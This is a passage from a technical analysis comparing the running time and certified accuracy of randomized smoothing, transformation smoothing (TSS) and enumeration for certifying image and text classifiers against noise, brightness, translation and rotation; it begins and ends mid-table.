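| 99,000 | 0.989 | certified up to 2.3σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | certified up to 1.3σ |
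| 60,000 | 0.595 | certified up to 0.2σ |
| 50,200 | 0.497 | abstention |

All five images need 100,100 passes, and each pass through ResNet-50 performs the same operations whatever the pixel values. Calculating the bound and the radius at the end takes negligible computation, so images of the same size should take nearly the same time. This is an inference from the procedure, because Cohen and colleagues report one time per dataset and no spread between images.

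Enumeration can stop at the first violation, but smoothing with a fixed number of samples takes as long to abstain as to certify a radius of 3.8σ. If smoothing times vary widely between images of the same size, the cause must be an added rule, such as early stopping, that makes the number of samples depend on the input.

### Reusing the noise

A program can save a little work by drawing the 100,000 noise patterns once and adding them to every image. The base classifier still has to evaluate every noisy copy of every image, so the number of passes stays the same. Voráček and Hein point out that each certificate remains valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent.

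Reusing noise patterns across images makes false certificates more likely to occur together, because one unlucky set of patterns can affect many images, but it does not raise the limit on their expected number. The patterns must also stay secret from anyone who chooses the images, because someone who knew them could look for an image that does unusually well on exactly those patterns.

Reuse saves much more time when the noise is slow to draw. Voráček and Hein needed such noise to fix a flaw in ordinary smoothing. Computers round the result when they add noise to a pixel, and the rounding can leave traces of the original pixel value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects these traces. For this classifier, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although the smoothed prediction was different at a distance of about 0.8.

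Their solution rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly from integer random numbers. Generating fresh noise this way raised the time per image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. Reusing noise brought the times back down to 9.9 and 8.7 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, certified accuracy differed from that of standard smoothing by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the flaw seems to matter little for networks not designed to exploit it.

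Storing 100,000 patterns at four bytes per value takes about 1.2 gigabytes of memory for CIFAR-10 and 60 gigabytes for ImageNet. A program that has all the images in advance can avoid this by drawing one pattern at a time and applying it to every image before drawing the next.

### Texts of different lengths

Images in a test set are usually the same size, but texts vary in length. A language model takes longer to process longer texts, so the time per input can vary even when the number of passes is fixed.

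Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AdaptDel* for smoothing methods that certify text classifiers. The certificates cover a limited number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions. Gaussian noise doesn't apply to words, so the methods delete words at random, and the language model RoBERTa classifies what remains. Each text needs 1,000 passes through RoBERTa to choose the class and 4,000 to certify it, with α = 0.05.

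Huang and colleagues compared four ways of altering the text:

- RanMASK hides 90% of the words behind a placeholder, so the text keeps its length. It certifies against substitutions only.
- CERT-ED deletes each word with a probability of 90%.
- AdaptDel deletes 90% of the words in texts of up to average length and a larger share in longer ones.
- AdaptDel+ chooses the deletion rate for each range of lengths by testing candidates on training data.

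The table gives the average time per text on an A100 GPU.

| Texts | Average length | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 134 words | 9.3 s | 2.6 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 words | 13.9 s | 3.3 s | 4.1 s | 1.9 s |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 13.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.9 s | 1.8 s |
| LUN news articles | 270 words | 14.6 s | 4.8 s | 3.2 s | 2.2 s |

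All of these times are for 5,000 passes. RanMASK takes three to four times as long as CERT-ED because the model also has to process the placeholders. Time also rises with the length of the original texts. LUN articles are on average twice as long as Yelp reviews, and take 1.6 times as long with RanMASK and 1.8 times as long with CERT-ED.

AdaptDel limits the effect of text length on runtime. On IMDB, it keeps about 10 words of a 100-word review and about 23 words of either a 231-word or a 1,000-word review. CERT-ED would keep 100 words of the 1,000-word review. With AdaptDel, extra words beyond the average length should therefore add little to the time a pass takes.

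The averages do not show how much runtime varies between texts, and the variation could be large. Huang and colleagues used length ranges for Yelp that run from under 28 words to over 887. One of the averages is also doubtful. In the table, AdaptDel is 23% slower than CERT-ED on SpamAssassin, but in a separate test on the same emails, Huang and colleagues found it 20% faster. The table's times include overheads, which may explain the difference.

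Robust texts take slightly longer in the step after sampling, when the program tests whether the certificate holds for one edit, then two, and so on until the test fails. A text with a larger certified radius needs more of these tests, and each test checks more combinations of edits than the last. This step takes less than 5% of the total time, so the passes still take most of it.

The table leaves out the 8 to 12 hours of GPU time per dataset that AdaptDel+, its fastest method, needs to choose its deletion rates. On LUN, AdaptDel+ saves 2.6 seconds per text compared with CERT-ED, so it recovers the 12 hours after about 17,000 texts. On Yelp, it saves only 0.16 seconds per text and needs about 209,000 texts to recover the 9.5 hours. Robustness is another reason to choose it. On LUN, AdaptDel+ raised the average certified radius from 4.9 to 10.7 word edits, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to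 95.1%.

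## Translation and brightness: the two methods compared

Smoothing with pixel noise cannot certify a visible change of brightness. Adding 10% to every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image is a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 39, while 100,000 noisy copies certify a radius of at most 3.8 even at σ = 1.0. TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, randomizes the transformation instead of the pixels. It certifies brightness using copies of the image with random brightness changes, and translation using copies shifted by random distances. Enumeration can check both transformations too, so the running times of the two methods can be compared directly.

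### Smoothing over the transformation

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and T(x; c) adds c to all of them. TSS draws c from a normal distribution with mean zero and, on ImageNet, a standard deviation σ of 0.4. If an attacker has already added b to the image, the random copies become

T(T(x; b); c) = T(x; b + c).

The attack therefore only moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to b. The flat-boundary argument behind ordinary smoothing still works, with a single brightness setting in place of 150,528 pixel values. The smoothed prediction stays the same for every b with

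|b| < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is 0.9, the certificate from one batch of samples covers every change up to 0.51 in either direction, including settings that no sample hit. A lower bound on p just above 0.841 is enough to certify the ±0.4 range that Li and colleagues tested.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with another setting, whatever the image. If that setting is the sum of the first two, as it is for brightness, the transformation is also additive. Gaussian blur is additive in the square of its radius, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 has the same effect as a single blur of radius 5.

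Contrast combined with brightness is resolvable but not additive. If the setting (k, b) turns x into eᵏ(x + b), then (k₁, b₁) followed by (k₂, b₂) has the same effect as the single setting

(k₁ + k₂, b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂).

The attacker's contrast change rescales the random brightness changes that follow it. TSS accounts for this by lowering its bound on p. It then tests the certificate at only two settings, the largest brightness change with the highest contrast and the same brightness change with the lowest contrast. Neither step needs another forward pass.

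Translating an image leaves a gap on one side. Li and colleagues fill the gap by reflecting the remaining pixels and treat the result as additive, meaning that two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. They point out that filling the gap with black would break this rule. Strictly, reflection breaks it too. Moving the row of pixels 1 2 3 4 one place to the right and then one place back should restore the row, but the 4 has left the image and a reflected pixel takes its place. The rule holds exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Enumeration doesn't need this rule, and Li and colleagues suggest brute force for images with black borders.

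### How many shifts there are to check

For translation, Li and colleagues also ran a VeriVis-style enumeration on the networks they had trained for TSS. Both methods had to cover every shift up to a given straight-line distance. There are roughly πr² whole-pixel shifts within a distance of r pixels. The table gives the exact counts for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits).

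| Dataset | Largest shift | Shifts to enumerate | TSS samples | TSS time per image | Enumeration, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 pixels | 197 | 100,000 | 10.2 s | 0.02 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 1,257 | 100,000 | 39.4 s | 0.5 s |
| ImageNet | 100 pixels | 31,417 | 100,000 | 161.9 s | 51 s |

Li and colleagues report no running times for the enumeration, so the last column estimates them by multiplying the number of shifts by TSS's average time per sample. This rate is fair because both methods ran the same networks. On MNIST, start-up would probably take longer than the 197 passes. The estimates apply to images that pass every check.

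Enumeration needs about 500 times fewer passes than TSS on MNIST, 80 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 3 times fewer on ImageNet. Its advantage shrinks because the number of shifts grows with the square of the distance, while the number of samples TSS uses stays at 100,000.

### Two different classifiers

TSS certified more images than enumeration on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Smoothed classifier, accuracy without shifts | Smoothed classifier, certified accuracy (TSS) | Base classifier, certified accuracy (enumeration) |
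|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 80.8% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 50.0% | 43.2% |

The last two columns describe different classifiers. Enumeration certifies the base classifier, which classifies the image once, while TSS certifies the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on many shifted copies. Suppose the base classifier mislabels a CIFAR-10 image at five scattered shifts out of 1,257. Enumeration correctly finds that the base classifier is not robust on this image, but the smoothed classifier may well be, because five shifts barely affect the vote.

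The enumeration results are exact, so no better certifier could raise the 65.0% of tested CIFAR-10 images that the base classifier gets right at every allowed shift. The TSS results are lower bounds. When Li and colleagues attacked the smoothed ImageNet classifier with 100 random shifts per image, it still got 69.2% of the images right. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between the certified 50.0% and 69.2%, apart from the small error probability of the certificates.

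Part of that gap comes from the choice of σ, the standard deviation of the random shifts. The 50.0% is for σ = 30 pixels. At 40 pixels, certified accuracy rises to 55.4%. At 20 pixels it is zero, because a shift of 100 pixels is then five standard deviations and, with 100,000 samples, the method can certify at most 3.8.

Certification time alone is not enough to rank the two methods, because the smoothed classifier, which is the more robust one, also takes longer to make predictions after certification. Each prediction requires a vote over many forward passes (100 in the fast prediction test of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter), while the base classifier needs only one pass.

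For translation, however, enumeration could also certify the smoothed classifier. TSS rounds each random shift to whole pixels, so there are finitely many shifted copies, each with a known probability. If pixels shifted off one side re-enter on the opposite side, a 28-by-28 image has only 784 shifted versions. A program could run the network once on each version, store the 784 labels and calculate p exactly as a weighted sum. It could then reuse the labels with the weights moved to calculate the smoothed prediction for every shift an attacker might choose.

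Running the classifier once on every shifted version of an image would determine, without statistical error, whether the smoothed classifier is robust. This would take 784 passes on MNIST, 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and 50,176 on ImageNet. With 100,000 random shifts, TSS evaluates each version of an MNIST image about 128 times on average. These counts follow from the definitions, and Li and colleagues did not run such a test.

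### Is the number of brightness settings finite?

The two groups disagree about whether brightness settings can be enumerated. Pei and colleagues check 200 settings and call the range fully covered. Li and colleagues write that enumerating all settings is generally infeasible because the settings are "typically continuous". A diagram in the conference version of their TSS paper accordingly lists translation under "discrete" and brightness and contrast under "continuous". Their comparison therefore has no enumeration result for brightness.

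Each group is right for its own pixel format. In the whole-number format of Pei and colleagues, the ±40% brightness range that Li and colleagues tested allows changes of up to 102 levels in either direction, or 205 settings including no change. At the rate the TSS brightness test processed images on ImageNet, checking all 205 would take about a tenth of a second, compared with 45.1 seconds for TSS.

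Li and colleagues convert the pixels to fractions and never round them back to 256 levels, so checking whole-number brightness settings no longer covers the range. Computer arithmetic still rounds, but in 32-bit precision a pixel that starts at 0.5 takes more than 13 million values over this range. Pixels with other starting values round at other points, so the number of distinct images can reach the billions.

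The right format depends on where the brightness changes. The 205 settings cover every case if someone edits a stored 8-bit photograph, but not if software adjusts brightness inside the network's input pipeline. A change in the light falling on a camera fits neither case well. The camera rounds only after the light has changed, so two pixels stored at the same level may move to the next level at different moments, and whole-number steps applied to the stored file miss some of the resulting images.

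The formats also differ at the ends of the scale. In an 8-bit image, adding 100 to a pixel of 200 gives 255, the format's highest value. Subtracting 100 then gives 155 rather than 200, so brightness changes with this cut-off, called clipping, are not additive. TSS leaves out clipping and lets pixel values exceed 1, so its certificate does not cover an 8-bit image in which some pixels reach black or white. Li and colleagues suggest adding the two cut-off values to the transformation's settings, which would extend TSS to clipped images. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier smoothing method for contrast that takes 8-bit storage into account.

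Building the rounding into the system, as Jia and Rinard did, would remove the ambiguity for changes applied to a stored image, as long as the list of settings matches how the software rounds.

### Unexplained differences in running time

TSS uses 100,000 samples for every resolvable transformation. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on the same type of GPU, with one network architecture per dataset. Even so, the average time per image varies by up to a factor of ten within a dataset.

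| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.1 s | 4.4 s | 45.1 s |
| Gaussian blur | 7.9 s | 30.9 s | 45.7 s |
| Translation | 10.2 s | 39.4 s | 161.9 s |
| Contrast and brightness | 9.8 s | 45.0 s | 325.6 s |
| All four combined | 12.9 s | 43.1 s | 238.1 s |

Li and colleagues do not explain the differences, which are hard to attribute to how long each transformation takes to apply. On ImageNet, all four transformations together took less time than contrast and brightness alone. Although brightness needs only one addition per pixel, it took almost exactly as long as blur on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 blur took seven times as long as brightness.

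Korzh and colleagues ran their own timing of TSS on ImageNet, with 1,000 samples per image. Certifying 500 images took 1,505 seconds (3.0 per image) for translation and 1,675 seconds (3.4 per image) for contrast with brightness. These times differ by 11%, whereas Li and colleagues' own times for the same two transformations differ by a factor of two. This suggests that most of the variation comes from the software or the conditions of each run.

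The brightness times are also surprisingly short. Voráček and Hein's measurements imply 9.8 seconds for 100,000 passes through the same CIFAR-10 architecture and 87 seconds for the ImageNet one, on a faster GPU. TSS took about half as long on a slower GPU. Perhaps the brightness runs used lower numerical precision, or skipped most of the samples on some images. The published averages are not enough to tell, so it is safer to compare the methods by number of passes than by these times.

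### When enumeration takes less work

Enumeration needs fewer passes than smoothing when the perturbation can produce fewer distinct images than the number of samples smoothing draws. The next table applies this rule to 8-bit images and a smoothing budget of 100,000 samples. The counts for contrast and for the combinations use Pei and colleagues' ranges.

| Perturbation | Images to enumerate | Compared with 100,000 samples |
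|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±102 levels | 205 | 490 times fewer |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 31,417 | 3.2 times fewer |
| Contrast, 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 3.1 times fewer |
| Brightness with translation of ±10 pixels | 80,000 | 1.25 times fewer |
| Brightness with contrast | 6.5 million | 65 times more |

For translation alone, the break-even distance is about 178 pixels. Combining transformations favours smoothing because each added transformation multiplies the number of images to enumerate, while TSS can keep the same number of samples. But it also makes a high p harder to reach. On ImageNet, TSS certified 70.0% of images for brightness, 61.4% for contrast with brightness, and 32.8% for all four transformations together, even though the last test used smaller ranges.

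The break-even point also depends on the sample budget. Korzh and colleagues certified shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. Enumerating these shifts would take 113 × 113 = 12,769 passes, about 13 times their budget of 1,000 samples. Enumerating brightness changes of ±40% would take only a fifth of that budget.

Using fewer samples doesn't necessarily lower certified accuracy much. With 1,000 samples, Korzh and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 68% for TSS on brightness, close to the 70.0% that Li and colleagues reported with 100,000. The two groups trained their own networks, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the number of samples alone.

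TSS could in fact manage with far fewer than 100,000 samples in most of these tests, because they ask only whether the image is robust up to a fixed size. If every sample gets the same class, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the smallest number that can prove robustness at 99.9% confidence:

| Test | Required radius | Fewest samples for TSS | Images to enumerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness ±40%, σ = 0.4 | 1.0σ | 40 | 205 |
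| MNIST, 8 pixels, σ = 10 pixels | 0.8σ | 30 | 197 |
| ImageNet, 100 pixels, σ = 30 pixels | 3.3σ | about 16,000 | 31,417 |
| ImageNet, 100 pixels, σ = 40 pixels | 2.5σ | 1,109 | 31,417 |

On the most stable images, smoothing could therefore take less work than enumeration in all four tests. Enumeration takes less work on translation and brightness in the published comparison largely because TSS uses 100,000 samples on every image. An image needs more than these minimum numbers if some of its samples get another class, and it could use all 100,000 if p is near the required value.

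The rule also assumes that the image is robust, because enumeration can stop at the first violation. If the user plans to deploy the base classifier, a short random search for violations is worth running before either method. A single failure of the base classifier does not show that the smoothed classifier fails, because the vote may still be correct.

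## Rotation: smoothing at hundreds of angles with early stopping

The TSS certificates for brightness and translation require that the attacker's change followed by a random change equal a single change of the same kind. Rotation with interpolation doesn't meet this requirement. Li and colleagues show that turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it once by 30 degrees, because each turn blends neighbouring pixels again. For rotation, TSS therefore goes back to pixel noise and applies it at hundreds of angles. A rule for stopping early makes the amount of work depend on the image.

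### From pixel noise to a range of angles

Pixel noise cannot certify a visible rotation directly, because the rotation changes too many pixels. But two copies of an image rotated by almost the same angle are very similar. TSS rotates the image to N evenly spaced grid angles and certifies each rotated copy with Gaussian noise. It also computes M, an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest grid image. The whole range is certified if every grid image gets the same class and

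R > M,

where R is the smallest certified radius at any grid angle. Every rotation between two grid angles then lies within the certified radius of one of them.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles, spaced 0.036 degrees apart, to cover rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because pixels near the corners would otherwise change abruptly as the image turns. The deployed system has to do the same, which discards about a fifth of a square image.

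The certificate starts from the unrotated photograph, but a deployed system may receive a photograph that someone has already rotated. With pixel perturbations this makes no difference, because a certificate around the altered image also covers the original if the original lies within the radius. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that this fails for rotation, because rotating an interpolated image back does not restore the original. One of their methods computes bounds on every original that could have produced the received image.

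Fischer and colleagues smooth over random angles and use a second layer of pixel noise to absorb the interpolation error. Each angle needs its own vote over noisy copies, so the total number of samples is the number of angles times the number of copies per angle. Another of their methods estimates the interpolation error on training images, so its guarantee holds for a random image from the same source but not for each individual image.

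### Bounding the change between grid angles

To compute M, TSS places n fine angles in each gap between two grid angles, rotates the image to each one, and measures the squared distance from the result to the grid images on both sides. With N = 556 and n = 200, this takes about 111,000 rotations but no forward passes. Li and colleagues report an average of under 2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, using 10 parallel processes. Without the two levels, the program would have to run the smoothing procedure at all 111,000 angles to get an equally fine grid.

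The distance could still peak between two fine angles. TSS allows for this with a number L, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Let gᵢ(γ) be the squared distance between the image rotated by γ and the image at grid angle i, and let δ be the spacing of the fine angles γⱼ. The bound for the gap between grid angles i and i + 1 is

Mᵢ² = ½ maxⱼ min{gᵢ(γⱼ) + gᵢ(γⱼ₊₁), gᵢ₊₁(γⱼ) + gᵢ₊₁(γⱼ₊₁)} + Lδ,

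and M is the largest Mᵢ. (Li and colleagues write √M for this distance.)

L depends on the image. For each pixel, the formula for L multiplies its distance from the centre by the brightness differences and the highest brightness nearby, and adds up the results. A photograph with bright, sharp detail near its edge therefore has a larger L than a plain one, and its M is likely to be larger too.

Most of M can come from the correction Lδ rather than from real differences between images. With 556 grid angles, the average M was 0.131 for n = 200 and 0.050 for n = 2,000. Because the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1), these two averages are enough to separate it from the real distance, which is about 0.03. The correction makes up roughly 95% of M² at n = 200 and two thirds at n = 2,000.

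The formula also adds twice the necessary correction. A quantity that changes by at most L per unit of angle can rise above the average of its two endpoint values by at most Lδ/2. Halving the correction would lower the average M at n = 200 from 0.131 to about 0.095 without extra computation.

### Progressive sampling step by step

Li and colleagues allow up to 10,000 noisy copies at each grid angle. Using all of them everywhere would take 5.56 million passes per CIFAR-10 image. Progressive sampling avoids most of this work because TSS only needs to know whether the radius at each angle exceeds M. The program receives the image, its correct class, M and the list of angles, and then works as follows:

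1. Rotate the image to the first grid angle.
2. Draw a batch of noisy copies (256 on CIFAR-10), run the network on them and update the count of copies that get the correct class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the probability of that class from all copies drawn so far at this angle, with error probability α/N.
4. If σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound) exceeds M, go to the next angle and start a new count. Otherwise, draw another batch.
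5. If the budget at this angle runs out, return "not certified" and skip all remaining angles.
6. If the last angle passes, return "certified".

Dividing α by N limits the chance of a false certificate to α, apart from the extra error from checking the bound after every batch. A false certificate requires a false pass at one or more of the N angles, and N chances of α/N add up to at most α.

The published loop draws another batch as long as the count is at most 10,000, so with batches of 256 it stops at 10,240. A "not certified" result is an abstention, because the image may be robust even if M is too loose or the budget too small to certify it.

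A deployed system doesn't know the correct class, so it would first have to choose one from a separate sample, as in ordinary smoothing.

### From one batch per angle to 39

Take α = 0.001 and N = 556, and suppose every noisy copy gets the correct class. After k copies, the lower bound is (α/N)^(1/k). An angle passes once this exceeds Φ(M/σ), so the number of copies it needs is

k = ln(α/N) / ln Φ(M/σ), rounded up.

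The times in the table assume 0.51 milliseconds per pass, a rate taken from a test by Li and colleagues in which M averaged ten times σ and no image was certified. The test's reported time was 5.2 seconds, which covers 10,240 passes if every image used up its budget at the first angle.

| M/σ | Unanimous copies needed per angle | Batches per angle | Passes for all 556 angles | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
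| 1 | 77 | 1 | 142,336 | 73 s |
| 2 | 575 | 3 | 427,008 | 3.6 min |
| 3 | 9,794 | 39 | 5,551,104 | 47 min |
| Failure at the first angle | – | 40 | 10,240 | 5.2 s |

At M/σ = 1, certifying 556 angles takes only 1.4 times as many passes as one ordinary smoothing certificate with 100,100 copies, because each angle needs such a small radius that one batch is enough. Once M/σ rises slightly above 3, the budget is too small to certify any angle, even with unanimous votes.

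The number of copies an angle needs depends as much on the votes as on M. At M/σ = 1, an angle passes after one batch if at most 15 of the 256 copies get another class. If only 87% of copies get the correct class, the angle needs about 3,400 copies, or 14 batches. One such angle adds little to the total, but if all 556 angles are like this, the image needs about 2 million forward passes.

Clear failures and clear successes are therefore fast, while narrow successes take the longest. A failure can also be slow if it comes late. At M/σ = 1, an image that clears 555 angles after one batch each and fails at the last needs 152,320 forward passes, slightly more than a successful certification would need.

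The order in which the angles are tested affects the runtime. The published list runs from one end of the range to the other, so an image that fails only near the far end takes almost a full run to reject. Li and colleagues expected errors to be more common at extreme angles, and one of their attacks tries those angles more often. With ten attempts per image, it cut the accuracy of a standard MNIST network to 15.4%, compared with 27.2% for uniformly random angles. Testing both ends of the range first should therefore reject many images sooner.

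Even clear failures take more passes than they need. If the network misclassifies all of the first 256 copies, the angle has no realistic chance of passing, but the program still draws the other 9,984. The program could also reject every image with M above 3σ before running the network.

### A tighter M saves far more time than it costs

Li and colleagues measured how the accuracy of M affects the rest of the computation. They certified CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. The table gives the results for σ = 0.05.

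| Grid angles N | Fine angles n | Average M | Time to compute M | Certified accuracy | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 s | 70.2% | 62.3 s |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 2.0 s | 42.0% | 490.2 s |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.9 s | 1.2% | 6.2 s |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.3 s | 0.0% | 5.2 s |

Reducing n from 2,000 to 200 saves 20 seconds on M but adds 428 seconds of sampling. It also lowers certified accuracy by 28 percentage points on the same network and images. The bottom two rows have short sampling times only because almost every image fails at the first angle.

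A similar test on MNIST, which combined scaling (resizing the image) with brightness changes, shows how much longer sampling takes when images are certified by a narrower margin. At σ = 0.09, raising the average M from 0.064 to 0.163 lowered certified accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.0%, but increased the average sampling time from 76 to 218 seconds. Nearly all images were certified in both runs, so early failures cannot explain the difference in time. The larger M required a larger radius at every step of the grid, which narrowed the margin.

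More noise is another way to lower M/σ. With n = 200 on CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.12 increased certified accuracy from 42.0% to 60.4% and cut the sampling time from 490.2 to 86.6 seconds. But the classifier's accuracy on unrotated images fell from 83.0% to 79.6%. (The figure of 86.60 seconds also appears in the published table for a different setting, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

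Adding grid angles can also reduce the total work, even though each one needs its own samples. Suppose M is three times σ at 556 angles and doubling the number of angles halves M. After the doubling, each angle needs one batch instead of 39, and the total falls from 5.6 million passes to about 285,000. The gain is smaller if the correction makes up most of M, because doubling the grid with n unchanged then halves M² rather than M.

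### Measured times

The next table gives the average times that Li and colleagues report. Brightness changes by up to 10% in the ±10° column and by up to 20% in the others. In the last row, the attacker can also change individual pixels, up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.05.

| Perturbation | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20.1 s | 52.8 s | 141.0 s | 2,358.1 s |
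| Rotation and brightness | 31.4 s | 62.3 s | 157.0 s | 2,475.6 s |
| Rotation, brightness and pixel changes | 35.1 s | 132.5 s | 520.2 s | 3,463.8 s |

Certification for scaling works the same way, with a grid of sizes instead of angles. For size changes of up to 30% in either direction, certification took 17.7 seconds on MNIST, 42.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,201.2 seconds on ImageNet.

The pixel changes in the last row multiply the time by 3.3 for ±30° on CIFAR-10 but only by 1.4 on ImageNet. The reason is that the required radius grows relative to σ. When the attacker can also change the brightness by up to b and the pixels by up to r, an angle passes only if its radius exceeds

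T = √((M + r)² + (σb/σ_b)²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the random brightness changes. On CIFAR-10, σ is 0.05, so r adds a full σ to M. If M equals σ, T rises from 1.4σ to 2.2σ, and a unanimous angle needs five batches instead of one. On ImageNet, σ is 0.5, so the same r adds only a tenth of σ.

The published times appear to exclude the time spent computing M. In Li and colleagues' code, one script computes M and records its own running time, and a second script reads the result and does the sampling. The MNIST measurements also suggest this, because two runs where almost every image failed had nearly the same reported times, 0.80 and 0.79 seconds, although computing M took 0.74 seconds in one and 0.13 in the other.

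M doesn't depend on the network, so a researcher who tests several networks on the same images needs to compute it only once per image. Computing M for a new image raises the average time for ±10° on CIFAR-10, with n = 2,000, from about 53 to 75 seconds.

On ImageNet, computing M may take longer than the sampling. An example command in the repository uses 10,000 grid angles and 1,000 fine angles per gap for rotations of up to 10 degrees, or 10 million rotated images per photograph. Each image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as Li and colleagues' complexity estimate implies, scaling up the CIFAR-10 rate gives about 2.8 hours per photograph. The 2,358-second average may come from different settings.

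Larger images need a finer grid of angles because their outer pixels move further for the same rotation and more pixels contribute to the distance. With 10,000 angles and the ImageNet batch size of 128, even a photograph that succeeds at every angle after one batch needs 1.28 million passes through the network. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, the rate in the smoothing experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, that would take 23 minutes.

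### How much single images differ from the average

A typical CIFAR-10 image need not take the average time of 52.8 seconds. TSS certified 70.6% of the images for ±10°. If each of these took 73 seconds, the estimated time for one batch per angle, and the rest failed at the first angle after 5.2 seconds, the average would be about 53 seconds, close to the reported figure.

The exact match is partly luck, because some images must have needed extra batches or failed late. But the same calculation also works for ±30°. With the same spacing, the wider range needs 1,666 angles, and 63.6% of images were certified. This predicts an average of 140 seconds, close to the reported 141.0. Most images therefore probably take either about 5 seconds or a much longer time, about 73 seconds for the narrower range and 217 for the wider one, and few take close to the average.

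The gap should be much wider on ImageNet, where the classifier got only 46.2% of unrotated images right and TSS certified 30.4%. If every uncertified image stopped at the first angle, the certified ones must have averaged just over two hours each. If the correctly classified but uncertified images took as long as the certified ones, the average for both groups would be about 85 minutes. Either way, more than half of the images would have finished in seconds.

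These are reconstructions from averages, but Li and colleagues say the repository contains the certified radius and running time of every test image. Those files would show how many images needed extra batches and how late the failures came.

Despite the long computation, smoothing also adds less robustness on ImageNet than on smaller images. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary network fell from 74.4% on unrotated images to 37.0%. The smoothed classifier offers a proof for 30.4% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier kept 69.2% accuracy under attack and the ordinary network 21.4%.

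### Certifying random rotations, or avoiding sampling error

TSS needs the whole grid because its guarantee covers the worst angle in the range. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how likely a random rotation is to change the prediction. It draws 30 groups of 200 random rotations, about 6,000 passes per image, measures how far the network's class probabilities move, and computes an upper bound on the probability that the prediction changes. The method also certifies the ordinary network, which needs only one pass for each later prediction.

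The weaker guarantee does not rule out an attack. If the failure probability is one in a thousand for random angles between −10 and 10 degrees, the network could fail throughout a band 0.02 degrees wide. A random rotation would rarely land in that band, but an attacker can choose an angle inside it. Unlike TSS, the bound also relies on an assumption about how the changes in the class probabilities are distributed.

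Pautov and colleagues report running times of 60 to 2,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, depending on the transformation. Voráček and Hein's measurements on the same type of GPU imply that 6,000 passes through a ResNet-110 take less than a second. The longer times must therefore include much other work or cover all 500 test images together.

A user who cannot accept any statistical error needs a different kind of method. Cohen and colleagues, who developed Super-DeepG for uses such as runway detection, rejected randomized smoothing for this reason. To bound each pixel, Super-DeepG samples angles, as TSS does, and uses a limit on the rate of change to cover the angles between them. Splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals tightens the bounds but takes more time. DeepG solved a separate optimization problem for each pixel, which left time for few splits. Super-DeepG replaces these problems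 with formulas that a GPU can evaluate in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times faster.

For ±10° on CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images in 1.9 seconds each, and TSS certified 70.6% in 52.8 seconds plus the time for M. The two groups used different networks and hardware, so these figures do not show which method is faster on the same task. TSS needs only a network's predictions, so it can handle networks whose weights are secret.

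## Choosing the number of samples for each input

Ordinary randomized smoothing can also stop sampling early when the required radius is known in advance, as TSS does at each rotation angle. About a hundred noisy copies are often enough to decide whether an image is robust at that radius, instead of the standard 100,000, but a few images need millions.

### How many copies an image needs

To certify radius r, a program has to show that the top-class probability p exceeds a threshold p₀ = Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For r = σ, the threshold is 0.841. The number of samples needed depends on how far p is above p₀.

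Suppose a share p of n copies get the chosen class. If the true probability were only p₀, the chance of seeing such a large share would be at most e^(−n·KL(p, p₀)), where

KL(p, p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average copy provides that the probability is p and not p₀. The chance drops to the allowed error α when

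n ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(p, p₀).

When p is close to the threshold p₀, KL is about (p − p₀)² / (2p₀(1 − p₀)), so halving the gap quadruples the number of copies. The table applies the formula to r = σ and α = 0.001, with the 1.1 milliseconds per ResNet-50 pass used earlier.

| p | Largest radius if p were known exactly | Copies needed to certify r = σ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
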